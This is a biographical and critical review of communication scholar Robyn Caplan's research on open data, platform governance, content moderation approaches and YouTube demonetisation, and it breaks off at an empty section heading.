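# Robyn Caplan: career and research on platform governance, from Rutgers and Data &amp; Society to Duke

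## Education, digital media jobs and open data research, 2008 to 2015

Robyn Caplan is a communication scholar who studies how online platforms make and enforce rules, and how organisations inside and outside the platform companies shape those rules. She has been an assistant professor at Duke University's Sanford School of Public Policy since 2023, according to Duke's *Robyn Caplan*. Her main subject is content moderation, which she studied for years at the Data & Society Research Institute in New York. More recently she has studied the history of the verified badge, the mark (often a blue check) a platform puts on an account to vouch for its owner's identity.

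In this field, a platform is an online service that hosts, organises and circulates material its users make. YouTube, for example, stores the videos people upload and recommends some of them to others. Platform governance covers both the rules platforms set for their users and the laws and pressures that constrain the platforms themselves. It includes Reddit's ban on harassment as well as a national law that requires Reddit to remove illegal posts. Content moderation is the narrower task of deciding which user material stays up, comes down, reaches fewer people or earns no money, as when Facebook deletes a post that breaks its rule against threats.

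Caplan worked in online media before she began researching open data, the files that governments and other bodies publish for anyone to reuse. Open data was her main research subject until about 2015, before she turned to platform governance.

### Toronto and New York

Caplan earned a bachelor's degree in 2008, according to Duke University, from the University of Toronto, where she studied psychology and philosophy. In an interview with the Duke Initiative for Science & Society, she recalled learning at Toronto that what people call normal depends on culture and power. Most of her psychology courses were in cognitive science, and she told the Duke Sanford School of Public Policy that they had prepared her to think about AI and how people sort data into categories.

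In 2009 Caplan was a new graduate looking for work in New York during the financial crisis. Digital media companies were hiring, and over the next few years she worked for several of them, including the blog publisher Gawker Media and the internet company AOL, while continuing her studies. She interned at Gawker while working as a teaching assistant for a class on the business of media at New York University (NYU). Her entry in The Org, an online staff directory, dates the internship to 2010 and describes it as video research and editing, with some writing for Gawker.tv.

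Caplan's AOL job was apparently at MAKERS.com, a website on the history of the American women's movement that AOL ran with the public broadcaster PBS. She was its digital editor, according to Personal Democracy's *Robyn Caplan*, an undated speaker's biography. She also co-founded AppAutopsy.com, a web application that scraped data about digital applications and turned it into graphics to expose the applications' politics and values. The Org adds that she built it under the direction of Helen Nissenbaum, a scholar of privacy and technology. Of her work in these years, AppAutopsy is closest to her later research, because it started from the idea that software reflects somebody's choices about what users may do.

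Caplan had expected to study the history of psychology as a graduate student. She was a teaching assistant for Ted Magder, a professor at NYU, and took his course on global media policy. At the time, WikiLeaks was in the news, companies were moving their files to remote servers, and lawyers and editors were arguing over whether shield laws, which let journalists protect their sources, extended to bloggers and whistleblowers. Magder told her she had a knack for pulling such questions together and talked her out of studying the history of psychology. She finished a master's degree in media, culture and communication in 2012. Part of her master's work concerned jurisdiction over remotely stored data, since it is unclear whose law applies when a person in one country keeps a file on a server in another.

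### Open data at the Governance Lab

Caplan then joined the Governance Lab (GovLab) at NYU as a research fellow because she wanted to bring this work closer to policy. The Org dates the fellowship to 2014 and 2015, which fits the dates on the two GovLab reports she co-wrote. There, she was first interested in how governments used open data to improve communication among their agencies and with the public.

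GovLab's working definition of open data requires that anyone be able to get, use and share the data for free, that a computer be able to process it, and that whoever releases it protect private, personal and proprietary information. The definition first appeared in *The Open Data Era in Health and Social Care*, a report for the National Health Service (NHS) that Caplan wrote with four colleagues, including Verhulst and Noveck. They arrived at it by comparing the legal, financial and technical conditions in nine existing definitions. Only one of the nine they quote, from a project called LinkedGov, requires that the data identify nobody, a condition that matters a great deal for medical records.

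The same report distinguishes open data from two similar categories. Restricted data has had names and other identifiers removed, but researchers must still apply to see it. Published data is visible to everyone but hard to reuse. For example, if the NHS publishes a patient survey as a PDF without releasing the underlying file, people can read the results but cannot easily recalculate them.

Caplan wanted to know how the organisation of a government affects the data it releases, such as whether a city that employs a chief information officer differs from a city with no such post. There was some reason to expect a difference. The Sunlight Foundation, an American group that campaigned for open government, reported in *Pay Attention to the Leaders Behind the Data* (2013) that a 2012 executive order in Chicago made a chief data officer and a chief information officer jointly responsible for releasing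 data. The city released 21 more datasets when it created the posts. Many smaller cities had a one-person technology department, or left the job to a clerk.

That is weak evidence for an effect. A city government that creates such a post probably already wants to publish more data, so the extra datasets may be due more to political will than to the new officers. The job title is also a rough measure. As the Sunlight Foundation pointed out, each city defines the titles for itself, and Ann Arbor in Michigan had a technology board to advise its director. A proper comparison would have to cover authority and budgets as well as the organisation chart.

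Other open data researchers at the time knew that organisation mattered but tended to treat it as background. In May 2014 GovLab and the World Wide Web Foundation held a two-day workshop in New York on how to measure open data. *Towards Common Methods for Assessing Open Data* (Davies, 2014) summarises the resulting draft framework, which has four parts: context, data, use and impact. The first part lists organisational context alongside the law, political leadership, technical skill and the state of civil society. Caplan proposed to explain organisational context itself.

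### The report for the NHS

NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, commissioned the first of Caplan's two GovLab reports, dated May 2014, to learn how to set priorities for open data and measure its benefits. Caplan and her co-authors reviewed government publications and academic research, and they list 17 interviewees, at least seven of whom worked for NHS England. Two others had experience with city data programmes. Mark Headd was chief data officer of Philadelphia, and John Tolva had been Chicago's chief technology officer. Neither this report nor Caplan's other GovLab report compares cities.

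The paper drew six possible benefits of open health data from the literature. It could make hospitals accountable, help patients choose between them, save money, improve the results of treatment, make patients more satisfied and give new companies something to build on. The evidence for these benefits varies a lot in strength. One of the better cases comes from New York State, which published hospitals' death rates after coronary bypass surgery. Later studies found that hospitals with low death rates gained patients, and there were signs that publication shamed the others into changing their practice. Even here, a footnote describes the data as "somewhat mixed". An analysis of English prescriptions found that doctors in some areas prescribed expensive drugs where cheap generic ones would have worked as well. The NHS could save more than £1 billion a year if prescribing changed, but it had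 not yet made those savings.

Verhulst and colleagues acknowledged that much of the promise of open health data was "still anecdotal and unproven". An appendix gives an average score of 1.7 out of 10 for evidence of impact across 43 countries with some kind of open data policy.

The report's main product is a method for tracking the effects of open data. It proposes that the NHS record which dataset was released, who used it, how they used it, what the direct output was, and what changed in the health service as a result. For example, hospitals might publish their rates of *C. difficile*, an infection that patients often catch on the ward. Managers could then compare their own hospital with others and change their cleaning routines. The direct output would be the percentage drop in those infections, and the longer-term indicator would be a fall in preventable disease. A drop alone would not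 show that publishing the data had caused it, so the report also discusses methods for measuring impact.

The report's discussion of obstacles is the part closest to Caplan's own question. It puts cultural and institutional resistance first, before privacy, technical standards and the shortage of good analysis, and cites a Dutch study in which "closed government culture" headed a list of ten barriers. Officials may fear losing authority or being found out, and doctors may not want to weigh a dataset against their judgement from years of practice. The report's proposed remedies include a corps of volunteers with technical skills, a training academy, and a habit of sharing failures as well as successes.

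The report was not fully independent of its client. Tim Kelsey, the NHS England director responsible for patients and information, wrote the foreword and was one of the interviewees. He also co-wrote a 2011 article that the section on accountability relies on several times. This does not make the findings wrong, and the admission that the benefits were unproven hardly flatters the client. But the six benefits are best read as things to test. The authors had refined the list to fit the goals that NHS officials gave them.

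### The report on small businesses

The second report, *Open Data* (Verhulst and Caplan, 2015), moved from governments that release data to companies that use it. It examined 354 small and medium-sized American firms from the Open Data 500, GovLab's list of companies that build products on government data, and included eight detailed case studies. The Markle Foundation, an American charity, paid for the work.

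The largest group, 68 firms, worked in data and technology, followed by finance and investment with 39. Most of the firms relied on government data, and their most common customers were other businesses. The report's table shows 138 firms selling only to businesses, but the accompanying text gives 135. A larger error is that the report lists technology, finance, business and legal services, and health care as the heaviest users of open data, although its table has 38 firms under "governance", more than business and legal services (28) or health care (27). Elsewhere, the report presents the same four as the sectors with the most potential, but that judgement is also based on regulation and wider trends, so the counts alone cannot confirm or refute it.

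The account of how companies turn free government data into products they can sell is more useful. Raw government data is often full of errors and gaps, so the first step is to clean it, as Calcbench did with the financial reports that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The second step is to bring scattered sources together. Aunt Bertha collected information on social programmes from many agencies and made it searchable in one place. A firm can then combine public data with other sources, as BuildZoom did to score building contractors so that homeowners could check them before hiring. The last step is analysis. Roadify, a public transport application, used its data to predict which routes would serve travellers best. In 2012 it also licensed its New York transit data to a Brooklyn arena, which showed it on screens to people attending events.

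Verhulst and Caplan called open data "a great equalizer" because small firms cannot afford the private data and tools that large ones buy, but their study could not establish that it was. According to GovLab's *Open Data 500*, the project's staff found companies by asking experts, searching online and inviting suggestions from GovLab's own network. The resulting list covers firms that already used open data and no comparable firms that did not, so it cannot show how much the data contributed to anyone's growth. The best argument against the claim is in the report's own chapter on obstacles, which cites a British study of 42 million open records that found 22 different conventions for naming files, along with many other faults. Checking such data takes advanced programming skills. Open data might therefore widen the gap between companies that can pay for those skills and companies that cannot,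 as Verhulst and Caplan acknowledged.

The work has lasted better as a record of who uses which data. The World Bank's *The potential of open data to help businesses* (2021) credits Verhulst and Caplan for a diagram that links 500 American firms to the federal departments whose data they use. Finance and investment firms, for instance, used data from 19 departments and agencies. According to the World Bank paper, there is little systematic information of this kind for poorer countries.

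### Rutgers and Data & Society

By the time of the GovLab fellowship, Caplan was already a doctoral student, on a fellowship at the School of Communication and Information at Rutgers University in New Jersey. Her biography from that period lists her interests as information policy, open data, medical informatics and the ethics of legislating on data, but doesn't mention social media. Her adviser was Philip M. Napoli, a scholar of media policy, according to Data & Society's *Robyn Caplan*. She planned to write her dissertation on how the internal workings of governments affect their open data programmes, including the question about chief information officers, but finished a different dissertation in 2021.

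Her interest in open data also led to a job at Data & Society, an independent non-profit research institute in New York. danah boyd, a technology researcher who writes her name in lower case, founded it in 2013 to study the social, cultural and political effects of technologies built on data. Inside Philanthropy's *A New Think Tank on Data and Society* reported two early grants worth $1.2 million from the MacArthur Foundation and named Gates, Omidyar and Ford among the other backers. The institute had about forty staff by 2022, according to Data & Society (2022). boyd led the board until that year, and Caplan describes her as a mentor.

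Duke lists Caplan as a senior researcher at the institute from 2015 to 2023, although the institute's profile from her doctoral years lists her as a researcher. She worked on government data policy, among other subjects, until the institute won a grant to study algorithms and control of the public sphere and put her in charge of the research.

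## Algorithms, news and Facebook: research at Data & Society, 2015 to 2018

The grant's subject was the public sphere, the part of social life in which people discuss common problems and form opinions about them. By then, Facebook, Google and Twitter were using software to select much of the news that people discussed. Caplan was an obvious choice to lead the work because, as she told the Duke Sanford School of Public Policy, nobody else at the institute had a background in media studies or had worked in digital media. She thought the subject too messy to become her whole career and doubted that it had any right answers, but it replaced the dissertation she had planned on open data.

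Her open data work at the institute had included *Open Data, the Criminal Justice System, and the Police Data Initiative* (Caplan, Rosenblat and boyd, 2015), a paper on a White House pilot programme in which police departments promised to release records of their dealings with the public. By that autumn, 26 of about 18,000 state and local agencies had joined. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil wrote on her blog mathbabe that her main lesson from the paper was that police cannot open data they never collect (*Uncollected Criminal Justice Data*, 2015). The Police Data Initiative later listed datasets from more than 130 agencies, still under 1% of the total.

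### Who controls the public sphere

The Open Society Foundations and the MacArthur Foundation funded the new project, according to Data & Society's *Algorithms and Publics*. It began with case studies on subjects such as censorship and misinformation, and the institute held a workshop on them in February 2016. Two papers followed in May. In *Who Controls the Public Sphere in an Era of Algorithms?*, Reed and boyd (2016) covered the history of ideas about media and democracy. In a companion paper with the same main title, Caplan and boyd (2016) collected current concerns and proposed remedies.

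Caplan and boyd opened with a Facebook experiment during the 2010 American elections. Facebook showed some users an "I Voted" button and told them which friends had voted. This raised turnout slightly, by as many as 400,000 voters according to Caplan and boyd. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain coined the term "digital gerrymandering" for the danger that a company could send such a reminder mainly to people likely to support one party. Caplan and boyd also worried that algorithms perform editorial work without the duties that editors have, that governments press companies to promote or bury material, and that automated accounts can make a topic look popular enough to reach a trending list.

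Another of their cases shows why reading the code may not reveal prejudice. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, found that Google searches for names common among black Americans were more likely to bring up advertisements for arrest records. She attributed this to Google's system learning from users which advertisements attracted interest. If so, an inspector could search the program for prejudice and find only a rule that favours popular advertisements.

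Caplan and boyd found a weakness in every remedy. Publishing an algorithm reveals little when its results depend on each user's past behaviour. Outsiders can test a system by comparing its inputs and outputs, but few people have the skills, and the harm has usually happened by the time they test it. Training designers in ethics leaves a small group of engineers to decide what is good for everyone else. The paper does not recommend any of these remedies over the others, so it is more useful as a survey of the debate than as a policy proposal.

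Caplan took a firmer position in the press. Data & Society's *Mediation, Automation, Power* (2016) records two pieces she wrote that year for a debate page of *The New York Times*. The May headline called Facebook a media company, "like it or not", and in December she urged the company to change its financial incentives.

### Technology companies or media companies

She developed the May argument with Philip Napoli, her doctoral adviser, who had by then moved to the Duke school she joined in 2023. They presented it at a telecommunications policy conference as *When Media Companies Insist They're Not Media Companies and Why it Matters* (Napoli and Caplan, 2016). The journal *First Monday* published the revised version in May 2017 as "Why media companies insist they're not media companies". An Argentine journal published a Spanish translation, *Por qué las empresas de medios insisten en que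 no son empresas de medios*, in 2019.

Google, Facebook and Twitter had long described themselves as technology companies, most often arguing that they did not produce content. Apple said the same, and Steve Jobs cut short an interview with *Esquire* when the interviewer suggested that Apple was becoming a media company. Napoli and Caplan replied that distribution is as much a part of the media business as production. Cable and satellite television began by carrying other people's programmes, and the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulated them anyway. In their 2017 article, Napoli and Caplan also drew a comparison with shops and cinemas, which hand finished work to customers but which few people would call media companies. They thought Netflix was closer to a cable system than to a cinema because it sends films to its audience over an electronic network.

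Executives also cited their staff's technical backgrounds. Eric Schmidt said that Google was a technology company because three computer scientists ran it. But early radio companies such as RCA and Marconi also depended on engineers, and radio was still a medium.

The companies also argued that algorithms, not editors, decide what people see. Napoli and Caplan answered that engineers choose what an algorithm favours, and that newspapers and broadcasters have always tried to work out what their audiences want. The companies employed editors too. Snapchat had about 75 editorial staff, and in May 2016 the website Gizmodo reported that workers on Facebook's Trending list had suppressed conservative news. The same year, a Norwegian journalist posted a famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Facebook removed it, then restored it after protests. The editor of the Norwegian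 newspaper *Aftenposten*, Espen Egil Hansen, called Mark Zuckerberg "the world's most powerful editor" in an open letter that Stratechery's *Facebook Versus the Media* quotes. Hansen also admitted that his paper did not want to avoid Facebook, because it was a good way to distribute journalism.

Napoli and Caplan's best point is that most of these companies gather an audience and sell it to advertisers, who compare Facebook with television and print when they plan a campaign. That describes Facebook, Google and Twitter well, but it hardly fits Apple, which earns most of its income from devices.

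Napoli and Caplan saw two motives for platforms to resist the media label. Investors value technology companies more highly than media companies, and media companies face more regulation. Uber similarly called itself a technology company, which would exempt it from transport rules if regulators agreed. *What Are Media?* (2026), an article in the *International Journal of Communication*, still cites Napoli and Caplan for the claim that platforms avoid the media label largely to escape regulation.

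The conference paper explains most fully what the label might change. American regulators have often regulated electronic media more heavily than other industries. Under the Fairness Doctrine, broadcasters had to give comparable coverage to opposing views on controversial issues. Cable systems had to carry local television stations. For about two decades the government limited how many of their prime-time programmes the three big television networks could own, and media mergers still faced a separate public-interest review. Napoli and Caplan invited readers to imagine Facebook under a Fairness Doctrine. They also suggested that policymakers discuss ownership limits early, because platforms were starting to produce content as well as distribute it. They drafted no rule and conceded that most of the traditional grounds for regulating broadcasters, such as their use of scarce airwaves, did not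 necessarily apply to platforms.

Calling Facebook a media company matters less under American law than their argument implies. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects providers of "interactive computer services" from liability for carrying or removing user-generated content, as the Social Science Research Council explains. The protection depends on what a service does and who made the material, so the label would not let anyone sue Facebook over another user's post.

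This objection applies to only part of their case. Ownership limits and merger reviews have nothing to do with liability for users' posts, so Section 230 would not block them. Free speech law is a bigger obstacle. As Caplan and boyd had noted in 2016, the United States treats Google's search results as protected speech, and a platform that accepts that it is an editor may be harder to regulate, as a newspaper is. Napoli and Caplan therefore need platforms to resemble broadcasters in particular, and their concession about airwaves weakens that comparison. They suggested that the FCC, which had first claimed authority over cable partly because cable was ancillary to broadcasting, might likewise claim authority over social media as ancillary to internet providers. The FCC had classed those providers as telecommunications services in 2015 but dropped that classification in December 2017.

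The journalism professor Jeff Jarvis rejected the label outright. In an article that the Benton Institute summarises in *Platforms Are Not Publishers*, he argued that platforms are something new and that the internet's essential value is conversation, not content. Napoli and Caplan had reported that personal posts on Facebook were declining while professional material took up more of the feed. Both descriptions can be accurate, since Facebook carries both family chat and national news, but only Napoli and Caplan's gives regulators a reason to apply media policy.

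### How Facebook's feed shaped publishers

Caplan and boyd (2018), in *Isomorphism through algorithms*, asked how dependence on Facebook had changed news publishers. Isomorphism is the process by which organisations in one field come to resemble each other. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell used the idea in 1983 to explain why bureaucracy persisted even where it was no longer efficient. They predicted that the more an organisation depends on another, the more it will resemble it. They also described three pressures towards similarity, and Caplan and boyd looked for each in the news business.

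Coercive pressure comes from an organisation that others cannot risk displeasing. In 2013 Facebook's News Feed, the ranked list of posts that each user sees, favoured stories with many likes and comments. BuzzFeed and Upworthy wrote emotional headlines that urged readers to click and share. That October, Facebook announced that the traffic it sent to media sites had grown by more than 170% in a year, and BuzzFeed reported a rise of 855%. In August 2014 Facebook began to count how long people spent reading an article after they left Facebook, to rank stories with misleading headlines lower. Upworthy lost 46% of its traffic from Facebook in two months, and its co-founder Eli Pariser said he was moving towards Facebook's own measure, "engaged time".

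Mimetic pressure is the urge to copy successful rivals when nobody knows what will work. Caplan and boyd argue that much of what publishers called innovation was this kind of imitation. In a 2014 internal report, *The New York Times* held up BuzzFeed, ESPN and Quartz as examples to follow. Tribune Publishing, an old newspaper company, renamed itself "tronc" and promised to use machine learning to serve its readers.

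Normative pressure works through training and professional standards. Journalists learned to code, to promote their work on social media and to judge it by clicks. Caplan and boyd admitted that nobody knew how much of this was due to Facebook. Some of it was not, since newspapers were already asking for digital skills by the 1990s.

Caplan and boyd's evidence consists of press reports, Facebook's posts and earlier studies of newsrooms. None of it measures whether publishers became more alike. Measuring that would require comparing headlines, topics or staffing over time between publishers that relied heavily on Facebook and publishers that did not. Caplan and boyd noted that some publishers adapted less than others, and suggested research into why.

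The dates in the Upworthy example are also wrong. The article Caplan and boyd cite for the 46% fall appeared in February 2014, and the one on Pariser's new goals in May, so neither can describe the effects of a change made in August. An earlier change to the feed, in late 2013, may have caused the fall, but in the headline of the May article Upworthy blames itself, not Facebook. Caplan and boyd also wrote that publishers' traffic fell significantly after Facebook gave priority to posts from friends and family in June 2016, but the source they cited was a Facebook post about hoaxes. Napoli and Caplan had cited data that showed no meaningful effect.

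Publishers' dependence on Facebook is easier to establish. Fortune (2015) described a study of the 30 publishers with the most Facebook traffic, some of which had lost more than 40% of it. Facebook has since retreated from news. In 2023 it ended Instant Articles, which hosted publishers' stories inside Facebook, and began to block news in Canada after a new law there required platforms to pay for it. These decisions fit Caplan and boyd's description of a company that can change its terms for publishers on its own. They also make the paper dated, because Facebook can shape publishers' habits only while publishers can gain traffic from it.

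The comparison with bureaucracy is the more durable part. A government office sorts people into categories on a form, and anyone who wants something from it must fit those categories. Facebook's feed does much the same to articles. Defenders of both have promised impartial treatment instead of personal judgement. In Caplan and boyd's view, the comparison makes algorithms less mysterious, because societies have long tried to hold officials to account. It also shows why inspectors need to look beyond Facebook's code, which reveals little about why the company ranks news as it does and which the company can quickly change. Caplan and boyd suggested that Facebook could exempt news from ranking by clicks and likes.

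The analogy fails because clerks have to understand the rules they apply, at least in part, so a citizen can argue with them and a clerk can report wrongdoing. When software applies the rules, fewer people understand the whole system and there are fewer places to complain. In her 2018 report on content moderation, Caplan went on to study the people who still apply such rules.

Endacott and Leonardi later proposed a different mechanism. They argue that AI tools that make decisions for organisations will make those organisations' working practices more alike. Pariser knew what Facebook rewarded and changed course to suit it, but in their account organisations can become more alike without anyone making such an informed response.

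### The primer on algorithmic accountability

In April 2018 Caplan applied some of these ideas beyond the news in *Algorithmic Accountability*, a short guide written with Joan Donovan, Lauren Hanson and Jeanna Matthews for a briefing of the Congressional Progressive Caucus. It drew on a reading group that Caplan had run with Claire Fontaine at the institute in 2017. The guide defines algorithmic accountability as the process of assigning responsibility for harm when algorithmic decisions have discriminatory and inequitable results.

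The main example is COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Northpointe found in its tests that the program predicted reoffending about equally well for black and white defendants. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined its use in Broward County, Florida, and found that it more often labelled black defendants high-risk when they did not go on to reoffend, and white defendants low-risk when they did.

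Both findings can be true at once. Suppose 50 of 100 people in group A reoffend, and 20 of 100 in group B. A program flags 50 people in group A and 20 in group B, and 60% of those flagged in each group reoffend. By that measure, it treats the groups alike. But it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in group A who don't reoffend (40%), compared with 8 of the 80 in group B (10%).

Caplan and her co-authors concluded that, without a public standard, Northpointe was free to choose its own definition of fairness. They did not say which definition the law should adopt, which an auditor would need to know before starting work. They also wrote that COMPAS had imposed stricter jail sentences on black defendants. This goes beyond the evidence they describe, which concerns risk scores rather than the sentences judges pass.

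Another example is PredPol, which adapted a method for predicting earthquakes to tell police where to patrol. Arrest records reflect where officers have already been as well as where crime happens, so the program may send officers back to the same districts. Caplan and colleagues cited PredPol to warn against moving an algorithm to a new task without checking it again.

The primer calls for audits both before and after a product goes on the market, standard assessments of possible harm, and a clear way for injured people to get redress. It also calls for an independent auditing structure open to outside researchers and organisations. Facebook had just shut out independent review by restricting access to its data in response to the scandal over the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The primer cites one law as a step in this direction, a New York City bill to set up a process for auditing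 the algorithms that the city used. The council had passed the bill before the primer came out.

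## How companies make and enforce content rules, 2018 to 2023

Caplan's research on Facebook and the news examined the company's influence on other organisations. She then turned to the people inside platform companies who write and apply content rules. For *Content or Context Moderation?* (Caplan, 2018), she interviewed representatives of ten platforms. Most public debate was about Facebook, which she considered a rare type of organisation, and she wanted to know how companies with other missions, business models and team sizes moderated content.

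### Three approaches to moderation

Caplan called the first approach artisanal. At companies such as Vimeo and Medium, a small team reviews material mostly by hand, and the people who write the rules often work alongside those who apply them. On community-reliant platforms, such as Reddit and Wikimedia projects like Wikipedia, a small policy team sets the general rules, and many volunteers enforce them and develop norms for their own communities. Facebook and Google use the industrial approach. They rely on software and a global workforce, turn their rules into detailed instructions, and separate the staff who write policy from those who enforce it.

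Vice reported in 2018 that Facebook had roughly 7,500 human moderators, plus separate teams for emergencies, moderation software and worldwide consistency. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025), a study of people who work in moderation, describes outsourced reviewers who each judge hundreds of items a day.

The approaches differ in how they balance context against consistency. Context is information outside a post that changes its meaning, such as who wrote it and for whom. A slur might be an attack, a joke between friends or a quotation in a news report. A moderator with time to investigate can tell these apart, but two moderators may disagree, and users cannot easily predict the decision. A detailed rule helps thousands of reviewers reach the same answer, but it can make them treat the attack and the news report alike.

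For example, in 2016 Facebook removed and then restored the photograph of a girl fleeing napalm. The picture breaks an ordinary rule against nude images of children, but it is also one of the best-known records of the Vietnam War. Of the cases below, only the Facebook one is real. The others are hypothetical, but they follow what company staff said at two conferences in 2018, as quoted in Caplan's *Networked Platform Governance* (2023).

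At Vimeo, a moderator who was unsure about a famous war photograph would ask colleagues on Slack or in person. At Medium, staff would debate whether to keep it and eventually vote, although the head of legal said his view would count for more. Medium might also consult outside experts and its executives. Somebody would probably recognise the picture and explain why it matters. But the same team might decide differently about a less famous war photograph a month later, and small teams have gaps in their knowledge. When nobody on Vimeo's team could read a post's language, they looked for clues such as swastikas or found somebody who could read it.

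Reddit's policy director compared the site to a federal system, in which communities make their own rules beneath the company's. If a photograph passed the company's rules, volunteers who ran a history community could keep it while those who ran a community for holiday pictures removed it. On Wikipedia, the volunteer editors of each language edition decide by consensus, so two editions could also reach different decisions about the same photograph. Each decision might suit its community, but the site would not treat the photograph consistently.

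At Facebook, a user or a piece of software flags a picture, and a reviewer compares it with a written rule. A ban on nude children lets reviewers decide quickly and consistently to remove the photograph. Facebook took more than a week to reverse that decision. Gillespie (2018), in *Custodians of the Internet*, quotes Justin Osofsky, a Facebook vice president, who said that even with a clear rule, it would not be easy to judge millions of posts a week one at a time. Facebook could add an exception for historic photographs, but reviewers would then have to judge which photographs are historic.

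Caplan's categories reflect both the size of the operation and who does the work. Reddit is very large but depends on volunteers. Facebook also has volunteers, who run its groups, and Discord, which Caplan classed as artisanal, lets users moderate their own servers. The categories therefore work better as methods that a company can combine than as types of company.

Industrial moderation may also be less consistent than promised. In an interview, *A conservative YouTube star just lost his income stream for homophobic slurs* (Farrell, 2019), Tarleton Gillespie, who studies platforms at Microsoft Research, said that YouTube opts for consistency "in the absence of justice". He added that it cannot achieve that either, because thousands of videos say slightly different things in different settings. If he is right, a large company can lose context without gaining much consistency.

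Caplan wanted regulators to consider how a company is organised as well as what its users say. In *Content or context moderation?* she discusses NetzDG, a German law of 2017 that required large social networks to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint. The law exempted networks with fewer than two million registered users in Germany. That threshold accounts for a network's size, but not for whether it employs thousands of reviewers or depends on volunteers. Caplan also advised artisanal teams to write down their reasoning so that they could apply it more consistently, and industrial companies to train reviewers to notice differences between cases.

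Other researchers have since agreed with her complaint about the focus on Facebook. In *Expanding the debate about content moderation*, Gillespie, Aufderheide and colleagues (2020) argued that the debate concentrated too much on the largest American platforms.

Caplan returned to the comparison in *The Artisan and the Decision Factory* (2021), a chapter in a collection on digital technology and democratic theory. She treated moderation as private governance of speech, so the choice between a workshop and a factory was about more than efficiency, because users live under rules made by companies they did not elect. Her later papers cite the chapter when they discuss platforms taking on the role of the state. Company staff liked to compare their procedures to courts and legislatures. By 2023, Caplan had come to see this less as a sign of private government than as an admission that companies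 listen to others but keep control.

### YouTube's tiers

In 2020 Caplan and Gillespie published "Tiered Governance and Demonetization", a study of how YouTube treats the people who earn money from it. They collected 90 videos, posted between August 2016 and June 2018, in which creators discussed losing advertising income. They also interviewed six creators and traced the company's policies through more than a decade of its blog posts and archived web pages. Microsoft Research funded the study.

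The YouTube Partner Program, which began in 2007, gives some creators a share of the advertising revenue from their videos. Demonetisation stops those payments for one video or a whole channel. The video stays online, and its creator can still sell merchandise or ask viewers for donations. Most platforms have no such penalty because they do not pay their users.

Caplan and Gillespie used "tiered governance" to describe how a platform gives different users different rules, resources and ways to challenge a decision. Everyone on YouTube had to follow its community guidelines, but partners also had to keep their videos "advertiser-friendly", which ruled out vulgar language, sexual humour and many treatments of war or disaster. In return, channels with 10,000 subscribers could use YouTube's studios in cities such as London and Los Angeles, and those with 100,000 got a manager at the company.

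That manager could explain a decision or help reverse it. Smaller creators had to rely on the formal appeal, and if a channel had no more than 10,000 subscribers, a person would review a video only if it had at least 1,000 views in a week. Delays cost creators of all sizes money, because a video usually gets most of its views in its first day or two, and an appeal could succeed after most of the revenue had been lost.

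The public quarrel began in August 2016, when Philip DeFranco, a popular commentator, told viewers that YouTube had demonetised some of his videos. YouTube had only changed how it notified creators, but many of them believed it had tightened its rules. Real changes followed in 2017, after AT&T and Johnson & Johnson threatened to withdraw their advertisements over reports of terrorist and antisemitic videos on the site. YouTube came to rely more on machine learning to judge which videos suited advertisers. In early 2018 it dropped channels with fewer than 1,000 subscribers from the programme, including some that were already earning money.

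Creators objected to losing income, and one put the loss at 97% of advertising revenue, but they also thought the system was unfair. YouTube demonetised videos that Casey Neistat, a creator with millions of followers, made about the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, but it kept advertisements on the television host Jimmy Kimmel's monologues about it. Neistat suggested that the difference might be contractual, since Kimmel's network, ABC, could sell its own advertisements on YouTube. That explanation supports the complaint that established media companies had better terms.

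YouTube rarely told creators what was wrong with a video, so they ran their own tests. One uploaded the same video under two titles and reported that YouTube demonetised the "gay couple" version but not the "straight couple" version. Another said a video failed twice and passed on the third attempt. Some uploaded videos privately first, to give the software time to assess them before the public could watch. The two-title test shows why creators suspected discrimination when YouTube gave no reason, though a single test cannot establish how YouTube treats gay creators in general.

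Conservative creators and Republican politicians said that YouTube was punishing their opinions. Caplan and Gillespie found the same suspicion among left-wing creators and people who made videos about police violence or mental health. This weakens the conservatives' case, since their examples were not unusual. It does not show that YouTube treated all groups equally, because the researchers searched for videos about demonetisation, and a fair comparison would also need similar videos that kept their advertisements.

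They may also have understated the penalty. They stressed that viewers could still watch a demonetised video. But Kumar (2019) argued in *The algorithmic dance* that YouTube has little reason to promote a video that earns it nothing, so the creator can lose viewers as well as money.

Gillespie accepted some differences between tiers. When YouTube demonetised the channel of Steven Crowder, a conservative commentator who had used homophobic slurs against a journalist, Gillespie told Farrell that people with bigger audiences should meet higher standards. This is compatible with the 2020 study, because a platform can hold its stars to stricter rules and still give small creators an equal chance to appeal, which YouTube did not give them.

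Joseph and Bishop (2024) built on the study in *Advertising as governance*, which treats revenue sharing as a way for advertisers' interests to govern creators through the platform. Parkhurst (2026), in *Post-Genre, Post-Utopia*, found that creators of true crime videos still often face demonetisation. Tech Policy Press' *Beyond Content* reports that platforms publish almost nothing on their transparency websites about how they enforce their payment rules.

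### The doctorate and new affiliations

Caplan completed her doctorate at Rutgers in 2021. According to a Data & Society biography from her last years as a student, she was studying how the internal workings of platform companies affected their policies on disinformation and hate speech. She was also investigating whether regulation, advocacy and cooperation between companies could change those policies.

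In January 2021 Caplan hosted an online workshop with Meredith D. Clark and William Partin. They chose 60 participants from nearly 450 applicants, according to Data & Society's *Against Platform Determinism*. The hosts wanted research that acknowledged the power of platforms without using it to explain everything, and that also looked at the institutions and individuals around them. Data & Society's *Against Platform Determinism Academic Workshop Agenda* (2021) lists a talk on a platform governance network. She is a founding member of the Platform Governance Research Network, which held its first annual conference that year.

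Caplan was a fellow of Cornell University's Digital Life Initiative in 2022 and 2023, according to the Duke Initiative for Science & Society. The Cornell initiative is part of Cornell Tech, the university's campus in New York, and its founding director, Helen Nissenbaum, had supervised Caplan's work on AppAutopsy. Caplan is also an affiliate of the University of North Carolina's Center for Information, Technology, and Public Life, which her Duke biography incorrectly calls the Center for Information Technology and Policy.

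### Outside advisers and company control

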